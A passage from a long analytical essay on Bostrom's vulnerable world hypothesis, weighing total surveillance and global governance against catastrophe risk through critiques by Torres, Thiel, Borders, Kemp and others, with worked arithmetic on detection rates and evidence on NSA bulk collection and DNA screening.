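Longtermism matters more when people decide how much to sacrifice for safety. Torres gives the example of Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone and has argued that states should be willing to attack data centres abroad to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear war. Torres tells Farsight that this reasoning depends on humanity's future, since a nuclear war might kill five billion people but would leave three billion to rebuild.

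Someone who cares only about the living could reach a similar conclusion. Imagine that the attacks would reduce the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800 million lives in expectation, which would justify accepting up to a 16 per cent chance of the war, because

0.16 × 5 billion = 800 million lives.

If we also count the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth later, and assume that the survivors of a war would recover, the same attacks save 10¹⁵ lives in expectation. A longtermist who follows this calculation would support the attacks even if war were certain, whereas someone who counts only the living would stop supporting them once the chance of war reached 16 per cent.

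Longtermism can strengthen the case for surveillance or the case against it. If humanity would recover from the devastation, future people add relatively little to the case for preventing it. They would add a great deal if a black ball threatened extinction, but they would add as much to the case against surveillance if it could lead to a permanent tyranny. Suppose the Panopticon reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of an equally bad, permanent tyranny by two. A longtermist should oppose it, even though it would save 80 million living people in expectation.

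Expected value reasoning gives people little protection against temporary oppression. A century of surveillance, censorship and wrongful imprisonment could ruin billions of lives and still hardly change the total if freedom eventually returned. Torres makes a similar complaint about longtermists' view of climate change, saying that even a catastrophe that cut the population by 75 per cent for two thousand years would seem to them like a stubbed toe in a long life. The complaint is fair against anyone who relies on expected value alone, because they have a strong reason to fear a permanent tyranny but only a comparatively tiny reason to fear one that lasts a hundred years.

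### Requiring, permitting and excusing

Torres sometimes suggests that longtermism leads directly to harmful means, and sometimes only that rulers could use it to justify them. It helps to separate three claims: that longtermism requires authoritarian measures, that it permits them, and that people could use it as an excuse for them.

The evidence is against the claim that longtermism *requires* such measures. To support the Panopticon, a longtermist would also have to believe that it makes the far future better on balance and that no moral rule forbids it. Belfield rejects the Panopticon on the facts. Greaves and MacAskill limit their argument about what people should do to cases that break no serious moral constraint. In a passage Brennan quotes, Torres comes close to claiming that longtermism requires such measures, saying that longtermist reasoning "straightforwardly implies" doing everything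 possible for future people, even if it harms present ones. That follows only if one also assumes that the end justifies the means.

Whether longtermism *permits* authoritarian measures depends on the version. Its basic form is a view about what people should care about and leaves open what they may do to achieve it, so it neither permits nor forbids a police state. A longtermist who is also a strict utilitarian has to permit one if it would do more good than the alternatives. Torres is right about this version, and Bostrom's and Häggström's writings contain the relevant calculations.

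Belfield replies that other moral theories would also allow terrible acts to prevent extinction. Many would, but usually only when the disaster is close to certain and nothing else would prevent it. In an expected value calculation that counts enough future people, one chance in a million can be sufficient. Balwit says longtermists guard against this by warning one another not to follow expected value blindly and by giving weight to several moral theories. Anders Sandberg, who worked at Bostrom's institute and defends longtermism in Farsight, says longtermists constantly debate how to avoid extremism. These habits are sensible, but the calculation doesn't require them, so a less scrupulous longtermist could drop them.

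The claim that people could use longtermism as an *excuse* is the easiest to defend. Balwit accepts that an autocrat could pretend to act for the long-term future, but says that people could misuse many ideologies this way. Sandberg likewise notes that religions have caused wars and that the search for justice led to the Gulag. Both are right, but longtermism would suit a dishonest ruler in some ways, because the people who are supposed to benefit don't exist yet and can't complain, and nobody alive will be able to check whether the sacrifice was worth it. However, longtermists name permanent totalitarianism as one of the disasters they most want to prevent, which would make it awkward for a dictator to cite their theory.

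There is little evidence that governments have used longtermism to justify totalitarian control. Torres's essays quote alarming passages but don't identify a government that has justified mass surveillance by appealing to the far future. A Future of Humanity Institute employee also disputes Torres's claim that longtermists have been changing the world with "extraordinary success" in *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres's 'Against Longtermism'*. Sandberg says he has never met a longtermist who condones violence, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's proposal unless military attacks by states don't count as violence.

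The most serious actual wrongdoing in the dispute is the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supported longtermist causes. The New Statesman describes him as a "diehard longtermist", while Brennan stresses that effective altruists universally condemned what he did. His case shows that a prominent supporter could commit a serious crime, but it involved customers' money rather than state power. A government that wanted to watch everybody could more easily justify it by citing terrorism or a pandemic, which voters already fear, than by citing people who might live millions of years from now.

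## Why do Thiel and other libertarians see existential risk as a route to a world state?

Peter Thiel and other libertarians think people frightened enough of extinction will hand power to a single authority and then be unable to take it back. Torres fears what longtermists might do for future generations, but Thiel is more afraid of what ordinary people might agree to in order to protect themselves, since people can fear nuclear war or a runaway AI without a theory about the far future.

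Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He has presented his argument in interviews, essays and lectures about the Antichrist, a false saviour who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before it ends. His political argument doesn't depend on the theology, though the theology has attracted most of the attention.

### Antichrist or Armageddon

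Thiel explained his view at length in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. He began with two stories from the early twentieth century, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the other by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, the Antichrist is a charismatic man who comes to rule the world, but neither author really explains how. Thiel joked that the Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches and nobody can remember a word of them.

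Thiel calls this a plot hole and thinks the atomic bomb filled it. Readers in 1900 could not imagine weapons that might end civilization. After 1945, a man who wanted to rule the world could talk constantly about Armageddon, the final war, and offer to save people from it. Thiel says the man's slogan would be "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He adds that there is nothing wrong with peace or safety, but people will give up far more for them if the alternative is the destruction of everything.

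In *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, Jay Michaelson objects that Paul never gives the Antichrist the slogan "peace and safety." In Paul's letter, complacent people say it just before disaster strikes, while the righteous expect the disaster. Michaelson is right about the passage, which reads more naturally as a warning to people who ignore danger. But Thiel's political claim could be true even if he has misread Paul.

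During the Hoover interview, the host, Peter Robinson, played a clip from a 1946 film about the atomic bomb that presents the choice as "one world or none". He read a line from Bostrom's 2019 paper saying that problems of international coordination require "effective global governance". Thiel replied that "one world or none" and "Antichrist or Armageddon" describe the same choice. He thinks people who hear the first phrase will choose one world, because they don't want to die. The second phrase makes both options sound terrible, so it encourages people to look for a third. He thinks the biblical language "sounds crazier" but is more hopeful.

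Thiel dislikes a world state partly because nobody could leave it. Like Somin, he expects that such a government would tax people heavily, and he compares it to "East Germany with no escape". He also thinks that Bostrom's remedy would require police who could stop anyone, anywhere, from programming a dangerous AI, and that they would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to do so. Thiel imagines that a world government could take away people's freedom and then lose control of AI anyway, just as the Antichrist comes before Armageddon in the Bible.

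In June 2025 Thiel repeated the argument to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, quotes him as saying that "the default political solution" for existential risks is "one-world governance". Thiel told Douthat that something like this already happens with medicines and nuclear reactors, because other countries defer to American regulators. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* quotes him as saying that a mad scientist might have taken over the world in the seventeenth century, but that today "it's far more likely to be Greta Thunberg".

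### Why he names Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Thunberg

In September and October 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and somebody leaked the recordings. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he said the modern Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Greta Thunberg as examples of the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who "argue for world government to stop science".

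Thiel calls Thunberg, Yudkowsky and Bostrom legionnaires, or foot soldiers, but he doesn't think they know whom they are serving. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that he regards them as dangerously naive because they campaign for treaties, shared regulations and pauses in AI development, and a future tyrant could use the institutions that result. Thunberg represents the fear of climate change and Yudkowsky the fear of AI, while Bostrom wrote the paper that connects such fears to policing and global governance.

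"To stop science" describes none of them well. Yudkowsky, whom Thiel once funded, according to Gizmodo, wants to halt work on machines that could outthink humanity, which is a small part of science. Thunberg wants deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. It fits Bostrom worst, because he thinks better governance would allow technological development to continue safely.

In his third lecture, Thiel described tax treaties, sanctions and "financial surveillance" as existing parts of an "Antichrist-like system", and complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money". Even if this system is a step towards a world state, governments built it mainly to catch tax evaders, criminals and terrorists, without any help from existential risk researchers.

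Thiel continued the campaign in 2026 and increasingly aimed it at Pope Leo XIV, who supports AI regulation. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that he said at a festival there in June that the pope was inadvertently acting as a "Chinese communist agent". Thiel also published an essay with Sam Wolfe in the religious magazine First Things. *Corrupting the Katechon* (Farrow) gives its title as "The Pope and the Antichrist". Lichtenberg says the essay's Antichrist is a kindly administrator who speaks of ethics and safety and uses existential risk to justify sweeping powers.

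Lichtenberg objects that this theology closes the debate, because someone who thinks regulators are serving the Antichrist can hardly discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* reports that when Thiel took his lectures to Rome that March, Father Paolo Benanti, a former adviser to Pope Francis on AI, compared the plan to "theological regime change".

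### The argument without the theology

Leaving out its biblical parts, Thiel's argument is roughly that fear of catastrophe makes people want a world authority. That authority then blocks dangerous technologies, and since most new technologies are dangerous in some way, progress stops. Without economic growth, people can get richer only at one another's expense, so politics becomes nastier and rulers become more authoritarian. Under a world state, no free country is left to resist them.

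The years after 1945 are the best test of the first step, and they count against it. People were terrified of atomic war, but the Baruch Plan for international control still failed. Fear has done much more to strengthen national governments, as in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Thiel could answer that a worse danger might overcome the rivalry between states, but Bostrom, who would like states to cooperate, doubts they would do so in time.

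The second step is more plausible. Thiel's example of American drug regulators shows that officials can slow a technology in much of the world even without a world government. But a government that wanted to stay in power might slow some technologies and speed up others. It could neglect medicine, say, and keep improving its weapons and cameras.

The evidence that stagnation leads to tyranny is mixed. The Great Depression helped Hitler come to power, as Thiel's theory would predict. But the Soviet Union industrialised very quickly under Stalin, its most murderous ruler, and the stagnation of its last decades helped bring the regime down.

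Another reason Thiel links technology with freedom, according to the Catholic Herald (2026), is that new inventions create new centres of power, which prevent any one ruler from controlling everything. The effect depends on the technology. The printing press had roughly this effect, but nuclear weapons and giant data centres have given more power to the few governments and companies that can afford them.

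Thiel also argues that people should worry more about a world state than about Armageddon "because no one's worried about it". He says newspapers discuss nuclear war openly, while anyone who mentions the Antichrist sounds as if they come from another planet. Effective altruists reason similarly when they fund neglected causes. But neglect doesn't make a danger more likely, and existential risk researchers have not neglected this one as much as he suggests. Bostrom listed permanent global totalitarianism among the existential risks in 2002.

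### Who regulates the regulators?

Max Borders makes a secular libertarian case against surveillance in *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*. The American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, published the article in The Daily Economy. Borders imagines a gifted but troubled engineer who is editing a bacterium's genes in his garage and plans to release it the next day. He agrees with Bostrom that people like this make the world vulnerable.

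He rejects surveillance because he thinks there is no way to regulate the regulators. States have killed far more people than individuals or companies, and he thinks politics rewards arrogant and ruthless people. Even if a wise leader controls the system at first, a worse one will eventually inherit it. Belfield, a longtermist, also thinks states are more dangerous than lone individuals, so this worry is not limited to libertarians.

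Borders's main example is Covid-19. He thinks it plausible that American officials paid for risky research at a Chinese government laboratory, and that the pandemic began with an accident there. If so, the disaster began in a laboratory that governments were supposed to be supervising. Nobody has established where the virus came from, so the example can only illustrate his point.

Borders also misreports Bostrom. He writes that Bostrom would limit dangerous materials to a few closely monitored suppliers once universal surveillance is in place, but Bostrom suggests this as a narrower measure that could give some protection without watching everybody. The difference might not change Borders's mind, because he distrusts ordinary licensing for the same reason he distrusts total surveillance.

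This leaves Borders with few ways to stop the engineer in the garage. He quotes a friend who says the best defence against violence is to reduce the number of people willing to use it, and he recommends that people practise morality and check up on one another. Bostrom thinks that even halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would reduce the risk only slightly. Borders accepts that the risk would never be zero.

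### What Thiel gets wrong about Bostrom, and what he would do instead

Thiel treats Bostrom's conditional analysis as a political programme. He told the Hoover Institution that Bostrom's solution includes forcing people "to not have too diverse a set of views", because unusual views lead scientists to develop things they shouldn't. Bostrom writes about diverse motives rather than diverse views, and above all about the wish to destroy civilization. Thiel also combines several possible responses into a single plan, much as The Next Web did.

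Thiel could say that a ruler might use Bostrom's paper as an excuse, whatever Bostrom meant. That worry is reasonable and fits Thiel's description of the legionnaires as naive, but it doesn't justify his claim that Bostrom argues for world government.

Another objection is that Thiel offers no alternative answer to the dangers. He accepts that AI and nuclear weapons could be catastrophic, and says he wants a third way between Armageddon and the Antichrist. But in San Francisco he declined to give a "systematic formula" and told his listeners to think for themselves. A year later he gave four lectures in Nashville, about six hours in all, and Motycka complains in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that he never delivered what was expected.

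In the Hoover interview, Thiel suggested keeping world trade but having treaties negotiated by people who don't believe in free trade, because they would examine the details. He would also keep developing dangerous technologies, since he thinks a society without growth is "even more dangerous". Neither suggestion would stop a person who could kill billions with a homemade germ. Faster innovation might produce better vaccines, but it might also produce the germ sooner. Thiel is entitled to reject a world state without having a better remedy, but he is then accepting the risk of such a catastrophe to avoid the risk of tyranny.

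### The Palantir objection

Critics find it odd that Thiel, who warns about a surveillance state, co-founded Palantir, which sells software for analysing large datasets to police forces, armies and intelligence agencies. Michaelson calls Palantir the largest provider of surveillance technology to the state and says the authorities have recently used its products to find and arrest suspected illegal immigrants. He also quotes a 2004 article in which Thiel called for "the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services" as the path to a global peace under American leadership.

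Douthat asked Thiel whether the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel is building. According to Know Your Meme, a website about internet culture, the exchange went viral because Thiel answered so slowly and haltingly. Smiley, who attended the Nashville lectures, thinks in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (2026) that Thiel's wealth, influence and surveillance technology make him a strong candidate. Lichtenberg says the Antichrist Thiel describes looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him.

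Thiel's business interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't make it false. He could also defend his position as consistent, because a person can flee from a national surveillance state to a freer country, but nobody could flee from a world state. Thiel has also admitted that his own side is dangerous. He thinks the United States could be either the Antichrist or the "katechon", a biblical term for the power that holds the Antichrist back. Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with him, calls this one of Thiel's most unsettling points.

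The objection is still strong, because Thiel sometimes reasons like the people he criticises. In San Francisco he praised the CIA of the 1960s to 1980s, and recalled an anti-communism in which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". That is an argument for extreme measures against an extreme danger, though the danger is communism rather than extinction. Palantir's customers also show that a government can acquire powerful surveillance for everyday purposes, such as policing and immigration control, without invoking existential risk.

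### What would a ban on superintelligence have to monitor?

Yudkowsky and his colleagues do want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so it matters whether Thiel is right about the keystrokes. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of the estimated amount for GPT-4, released in 2023. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify, and governments would use intelligence agencies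 and whistleblowers to help detect such research.

The draft's authors say that people could keep using existing AI, and most of the monitoring would be of chips in large buildings. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16 of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years,

to reach the banned amount. Governments could enforce that limit without reading anybody's keystrokes. Thiel made his remark a year before the draft appeared, but it has more force against the ban on research, because a scientist can think of a better training method without a data centre. To find out, governments would have to watch people. The authors also concede that better methods could make the treaty less effective. If such methods let people build dangerous systems with far fewer chips, governments would have to lower the limit, and inspectors would come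 closer to ordinary people's computers.

### Opposite fears about the same reasoning

Torres and Thiel both quote Bostrom as a warning, but they disagree about who will benefit from his reasoning. Torres thinks rich technologists will use the promise of a vast future to excuse whatever they want to build, while Thiel thinks activists and officials will use the fear of extinction to stop them. Both also condemn Yudkowsky. Torres objects to his willingness to risk a nuclear war to stop AI, while Thiel objects to his wanting to stop it at all. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, so Thiel would presumably include Torres among those he calls legionnaires.

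Both fears could come true together if a world authority licensed a few large companies to develop AI and banned everyone else from doing so, which would enrich some technologists and stop the rest.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026). Someone who shares Torres's suspicions might ask whether the companies want rules to protect them from competitors. Thiel told his audience in Nashville that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

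## Would total surveillance and global governance prevent catastrophe?

Thiel suspects that a world government could take away people's freedom and still fail to prevent disaster. Universal surveillance and global governance would have to work almost perfectly to prevent it, and simple arithmetic shows how difficult that would be.

### The arithmetic of rare plotters

Suppose that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which makes 8,000 plotters worldwide. Suppose also that every state monitors everybody, and that the software catches 99.9 per cent of these plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. No existing test of dangerous intentions is nearly so accurate. The results are:

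- plotters caught: 8,000 × 0.999 = 7,992
- plotters missed: 8
- innocent people flagged: 8 billion × 0.001 ≈ 8 million.

Innocent people outnumber plotters by a million to one, so the system flags about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter it catches. A flagged person therefore has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter.

If governments jailed everyone the detector flagged, they would jail 1,000 innocent people for every plotter, ten times the number Bostrom expects a terrified public to accept. To meet his ratio, the detector could flag at most one innocent person in 10,000, and governments would still jail about 800,000 innocent people.

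The High-tech Panopticon is less crude, because an officer would check each alarm first. Even if the software raised eight million false alarms a day and each took 15 minutes to check, 250,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them, which is fewer police than the United States employs. False alarms would greatly harm the people involved, but they wouldn't make the system unworkable.

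The eight missed plotters are a bigger problem, and a second check would add to their number. If the officers were as accurate as the software and made different mistakes, they would clear all but about 8,000 of the innocent suspects, but they would also release about eight more plotters, leaving about 16 at large.

The harm from missing eight plotters depends on the weapon. If each plotter could destroy one city, the system would have saved thousands of cities and civilization would survive, but if any one of them could kill everybody, eight would be as fatal as 8,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching all 8,000, the system could miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000. It would also have to maintain that rate every year as new plotters appeared.

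On Bostrom's rough assumption that the number of attackers needed is about equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, reducing the plotters at large from 8,000 to eight removes

log 1,000 ÷ log 8,000 ≈ 0.77, or 77 per cent of the risk.

An imperfect system could therefore do a lot of good. But the remaining 23 per cent comes from the most destructive weapons, which eight or fewer people could use to devastate civilization.

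The same detector gives very different results if plotters are more or less common.

| Plotters in the world | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged for each plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 (one in 100,000) | 80 | about 100 |
| 8,000 (one in a million) | 8 | about 1,000 |
| 8 (one in a billion) | probably none | about 1 million |

Surveillance is most likely to catch every plotter when there are very few of them, but then almost everyone it accuses is innocent.

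### Can machines watch everyone, and at what price?

As of 2026, commercial AI models can process long videos with sound, describe what people are doing and answer questions about it. Recognising intentions is much harder, because a student growing harmless bacteria and a terrorist growing a deadly strain may make almost the same movements. Nobody has used a black ball, so developers have no real cases on which to test their software. Plotters could also learn what sets off the alarm and avoid it. The figure of 99.9 per cent is therefore only an illustration.

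Bostrom's 2019 paper estimates that the Panopticon could cost US$140 a person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That share is only roughly right. For the world's population of about 7.7 billion in 2019, the total would have been about US$1.08 trillion. This was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (about US$88 trillion, according to the World Bank), but 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (about US$135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By 2025, growth and inflation had brought the share just below 1 per cent at market rates too.

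The US$140 estimate is much less certain than the GDP figures. Bostrom gives no source for it and says only that the cost might fall that far. In 2025, Google charged about ten cents for its cheapest models to read a million tokens, the small units into which they divide their input. The models used roughly 300 tokens for each second of video. Processing a year of continuous video from one person would have cost about US$950, excluding the tag, the network and the officers. Checking only one second in ten would have cut this to US$95, but a plotter could have acted unseen in the nine seconds between checks.

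Bostrom also expects large savings from reduced crime, but ordinary security cameras have reduced crime much less than he expects the Panopticon to. In 2019, the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research and found that cameras reduced crime by about 13 per cent, with the clearest effects in car parks and no significant effect on violent crime. A camera around every neck might reduce crime more because it would be harder to avoid.

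### What mass surveillance has achieved so far

Cremer and Kemp write that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The best-studied example of such surveillance is the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The agency gathered the numbers, times and lengths of nearly all American calls, but not what people said.

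In January 2014, an independent federal oversight board reported that it could not find "a single instance" in which the NSA's bulk collection of US phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the country (Los Angeles Times, *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records*, 2014). Perez (2014) adds that in seven years the programme had helped to identify one terrorist, whom the police would have found anyway. Three of the board's five members supported its conclusions and two disagreed (ABA Journal, *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*).

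Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one that left the records with telephone companies until the agency asked for them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on this version in 2020. The new programme had produced one significant investigation in four years, according to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020). Fifteen intelligence reports had cited the records, but only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have. After receiving one of those two, agents vetted somebody and took no further action.

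In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, Cahall, Bergen and Schneider of the think tank New America, with their colleague David Sterman, examined the cases of 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism since the attacks of 11 September 2001. All of them had links to al-Qaeda or similar groups, or had taken up their ideology. Most of the investigations began with informants, tips from local communities or targeted intelligence work. Bulk telephone records helped to start at most 1.8 per cent of them, or about four cases. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA snooping didn't make America much safer, report says* contrasts these findings with President Obama's claim that NSA surveillance had averted "at least 50 threats".

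A reviewer on the legal website Lawfare called the study "fatally flawed". The study does leave out plots abroad, people the surveillance deterred and successes that officials kept secret. But the oversight board, which could see classified material, reached much the same conclusion about the telephone records.

Targeted surveillance has a better record. In July 2014 the same board found about 30 cases in which a programme that intercepts the messages of particular foreigners abroad had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot.

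A list of calls contains far less information than continuous video, so this evidence doesn't show that the Panopticon would fail. But more information doesn't help if officials fail to use it. Cahall and colleagues point out that the authorities already knew two of the 11 September hijackers were in the United States. They describe a similar failure with David Headley, a Chicago resident who helped plan the 2008 attacks in Mumbai.

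### Would every state take part?

Suppose the surveillance system covered 99 per cent of humanity. The 80 million people outside it would include about 80 plotters, ten times as many as the software missed among everyone else. If a single plotter could kill billions, one large country that refused to join could defeat the system.

Governments have sometimes managed to cooperate. Bostrom cites the Montreal Protocol, under which they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though he finds their record on climate change discouraging. Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 treaty that banned weather warfare after the United States tried to prolong the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. The treaty seems to have largely ended research on such methods.

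In both cases states gave up something they could do without. They have cooperated less when a weapon seemed valuable and easy to hide. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while international inspectors were visiting its declared sites. A technology that made a first strike safe for the attacker would be even more tempting, so states are least likely to cooperate on the greatest dangers.

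### Are individuals becoming more dangerous?

When Robin Hanson wrote *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in 2018, many people in the technology industry believed that new inventions were already making individuals and small groups more destructive. Hanson was sceptical because he had never seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or any similar threat.

The writer Kevin Kelly said in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than somebody could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Arson gives his claim some support. In 2003 a man used cartons of flammable liquid to set fire to an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, killing 192 people.

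Hanson also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do. Sandberg used an index of weapons' theoretical killing power, which rose faster and faster until the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon had about the same killing power per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. A reader objected that thieves who stole a bomb wouldn't have to pay what it cost to build.

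The vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't require the danger to grow steadily, because a single discovery could change the situation suddenly. Germs also copy themselves, so one person might start a pandemic without a support team. Still, Hanson's point weakens any claim that the danger is already growing, and so weakens the case for building a surveillance system now.

Others doubt that many people want a global catastrophe. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that most terrorists have an aim beyond destruction, so governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and probably less competent. Terrible attacks already seem possible but keep not happening, which suggests that they are harder than they look or that existing precautions work.

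Bostrom replies that a large enough population will include people with almost any motive. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Aum's history supports both sides, because the cult had the motive but lacked the skill. Despite its money and trained scientists, it never made an effective germ weapon, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed about a dozen people. Bostrom worries that a black ball could make that skill unnecessary.

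Surveillance might also increase the number of plotters. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković fears that growing surveillance would radicalise more people, whose threat would then seem to justify more surveillance.

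A novel is weak evidence that surveillance would make plotters more common, and Ćirković calls for more research. But the effect could be large. If surveillance made plotters ten times as common, the detector would miss 80 instead of eight. On Bostrom's assumption about weapons, surveillance would then remove only about half of the original risk, not three-quarters. Ćirković still defends Bostrom against some of his critics and accepts that an unlucky world might need something like the Panopticon.

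### Are governments and companies the greater danger?

Luke Kemp, like Belfield, thinks Bostrom's surveillance would watch the wrong people. Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime* quotes him as saying that nuclear weapons, climate change and AI come from "a very small number of secretive, highly wealthy, powerful groups". He names the military-industrial complex, big technology firms and the fossil fuel industry. He and Cremer add that the groups creating the hazards often control the surveillance. According to the publisher Penguin, his book *Goliath's Curse* argues that people must learn to control these institutions democratically.

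Kemp describes who has created the hazards so far, while Bostrom asks who could use them if they became cheap and easy. A government laboratory might invent a technique that any graduate student could later copy. Bostrom also relies on global governance, rather than surveillance of citizens, to restrain states. But if a global authority and its contractors ran the surveillance, they would be the kind of powerful, secretive group that Kemp fears.

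Such an authority might even look for black balls itself. Another writer on the effective altruists' forum argues that a global surveillance state would need to stay technologically ahead of the people it ruled, so it would develop AI to watch them and weapons to suppress revolts. It might also block inventions that threatened its position, including some that could have protected people from disaster.

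This is plausible for AI and drones, but less so for the deadliest weapons. A state without foreign rivals would need them less than states do now, and a germ that killed billions would probably kill many of the state's own officials. Still, a secret weapons laboratory can have an accident even if nobody intends to use what it makes.

The same writer objects that Bostrom treats the power to solve a problem as a guarantee that it will be solved. Many governments, for example, could stop subsidising fossil fuels but don't. A defender replies that Bostrom claims only that effective governance would make the solution simple, not that rulers would certainly choose it. This answers the objection, but it also means that global governance would prevent catastrophe only if the people in charge were willing and competent.

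### Narrower ways to reduce the danger

Cremer and Kemp would rather ban or suspend dangerous lines of research than put everyone under surveillance. They doubt that anyone can tell years or decades in advance which technologies will prove riskier. They also ask why speeding up some inventions and slowing down others should be easier than an outright ban.

Ćirković is more optimistic about prediction. He compares the people who would map future technologies to a good car mechanic, who doesn't know every part in detail but understands what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail. Researchers could make the map by combining expert surveys, patent analysis and computer simulations.

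The comparison is too hopeful because nobody has seen a black ball, whereas a mechanic has seen many broken cars. A good map could also be dangerous, because it would show a plotter where to look. Bostrom similarly says that assessing risks can increase them by producing harmful information.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is more practical than total surveillance. Before filling an order, the seller compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. This puts only a few companies and their customers under scrutiny.

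The law on screening was still weak at the start of 2026. In 2024 the US government issued rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace these rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. No federal law required every seller to screen, though a bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate early in 2026 would do so. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025.

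Existing screening also has gaps. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software failed to recognise them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Buyers could also bypass the sellers by using machines that make DNA in their own laboratories.

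Vaccines, masks, air filters and early warning of outbreaks protect people whether a germ comes from a terrorist, an army or an accident. They also don't require anyone to guess who is dangerous. Their main weakness is that they can arrive too late. Companies produced Covid-19 vaccines extraordinarily fast, in less than a year, but more than a million people died before mass vaccination began.

Whether a technology is a black ball depends partly on what defences people already have. Bostrom himself says that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes good and cheap enough. A germ that would devastate today's world might do far less harm in one with clean indoor air and vaccine factories on standby. This weakens a reply Bostrom's defenders can make, that ordinary defences wouldn't stop a black ball because by definition it devastates civilization by default.

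Several imperfect barriers can also be more effective than one very good one. Suppose that 8,000 plotters had to get past DNA screening, then controls on laboratory equipment, and finally public health defences, and that each barrier independently stopped 97 per cent of those who reached it. The expected number of successful attacks would be

8,000 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 ≈ 0.2,

compared with the eight plotters whom the near-perfect surveillance system missed. Real barriers would not be fully independent, since a skilled attacker who can get past one is more likely to get past the next. These barriers also suit germs much better than other weapons. If people could make nuclear bombs from glass and batteries, sellers would have nothing unusual to screen and filters would be no defence, so the case for watching everyone would be much stronger.

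## What would total surveillance do to civil liberties, and could safeguards protect them?

Total surveillance would reduce the liberty of billions of innocent people even if it caught every plotter. Some critics object to what officials would learn about people, and others to the power officials would hold over them. The difference matters for safeguards because designers can hide information from officials much more easily than they can take away officials' power.

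### What people use privacy for

People tell different things to their doctor, their employer and the person they love. The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that people need this control over what others know about them to have different kinds of relationship. Two friends become close partly by telling each other what they tell nobody else. Under the High-tech Panopticon they could still confide in each other, but a freedom officer might be listening, and the software that blurred their bodies would not alter their words.

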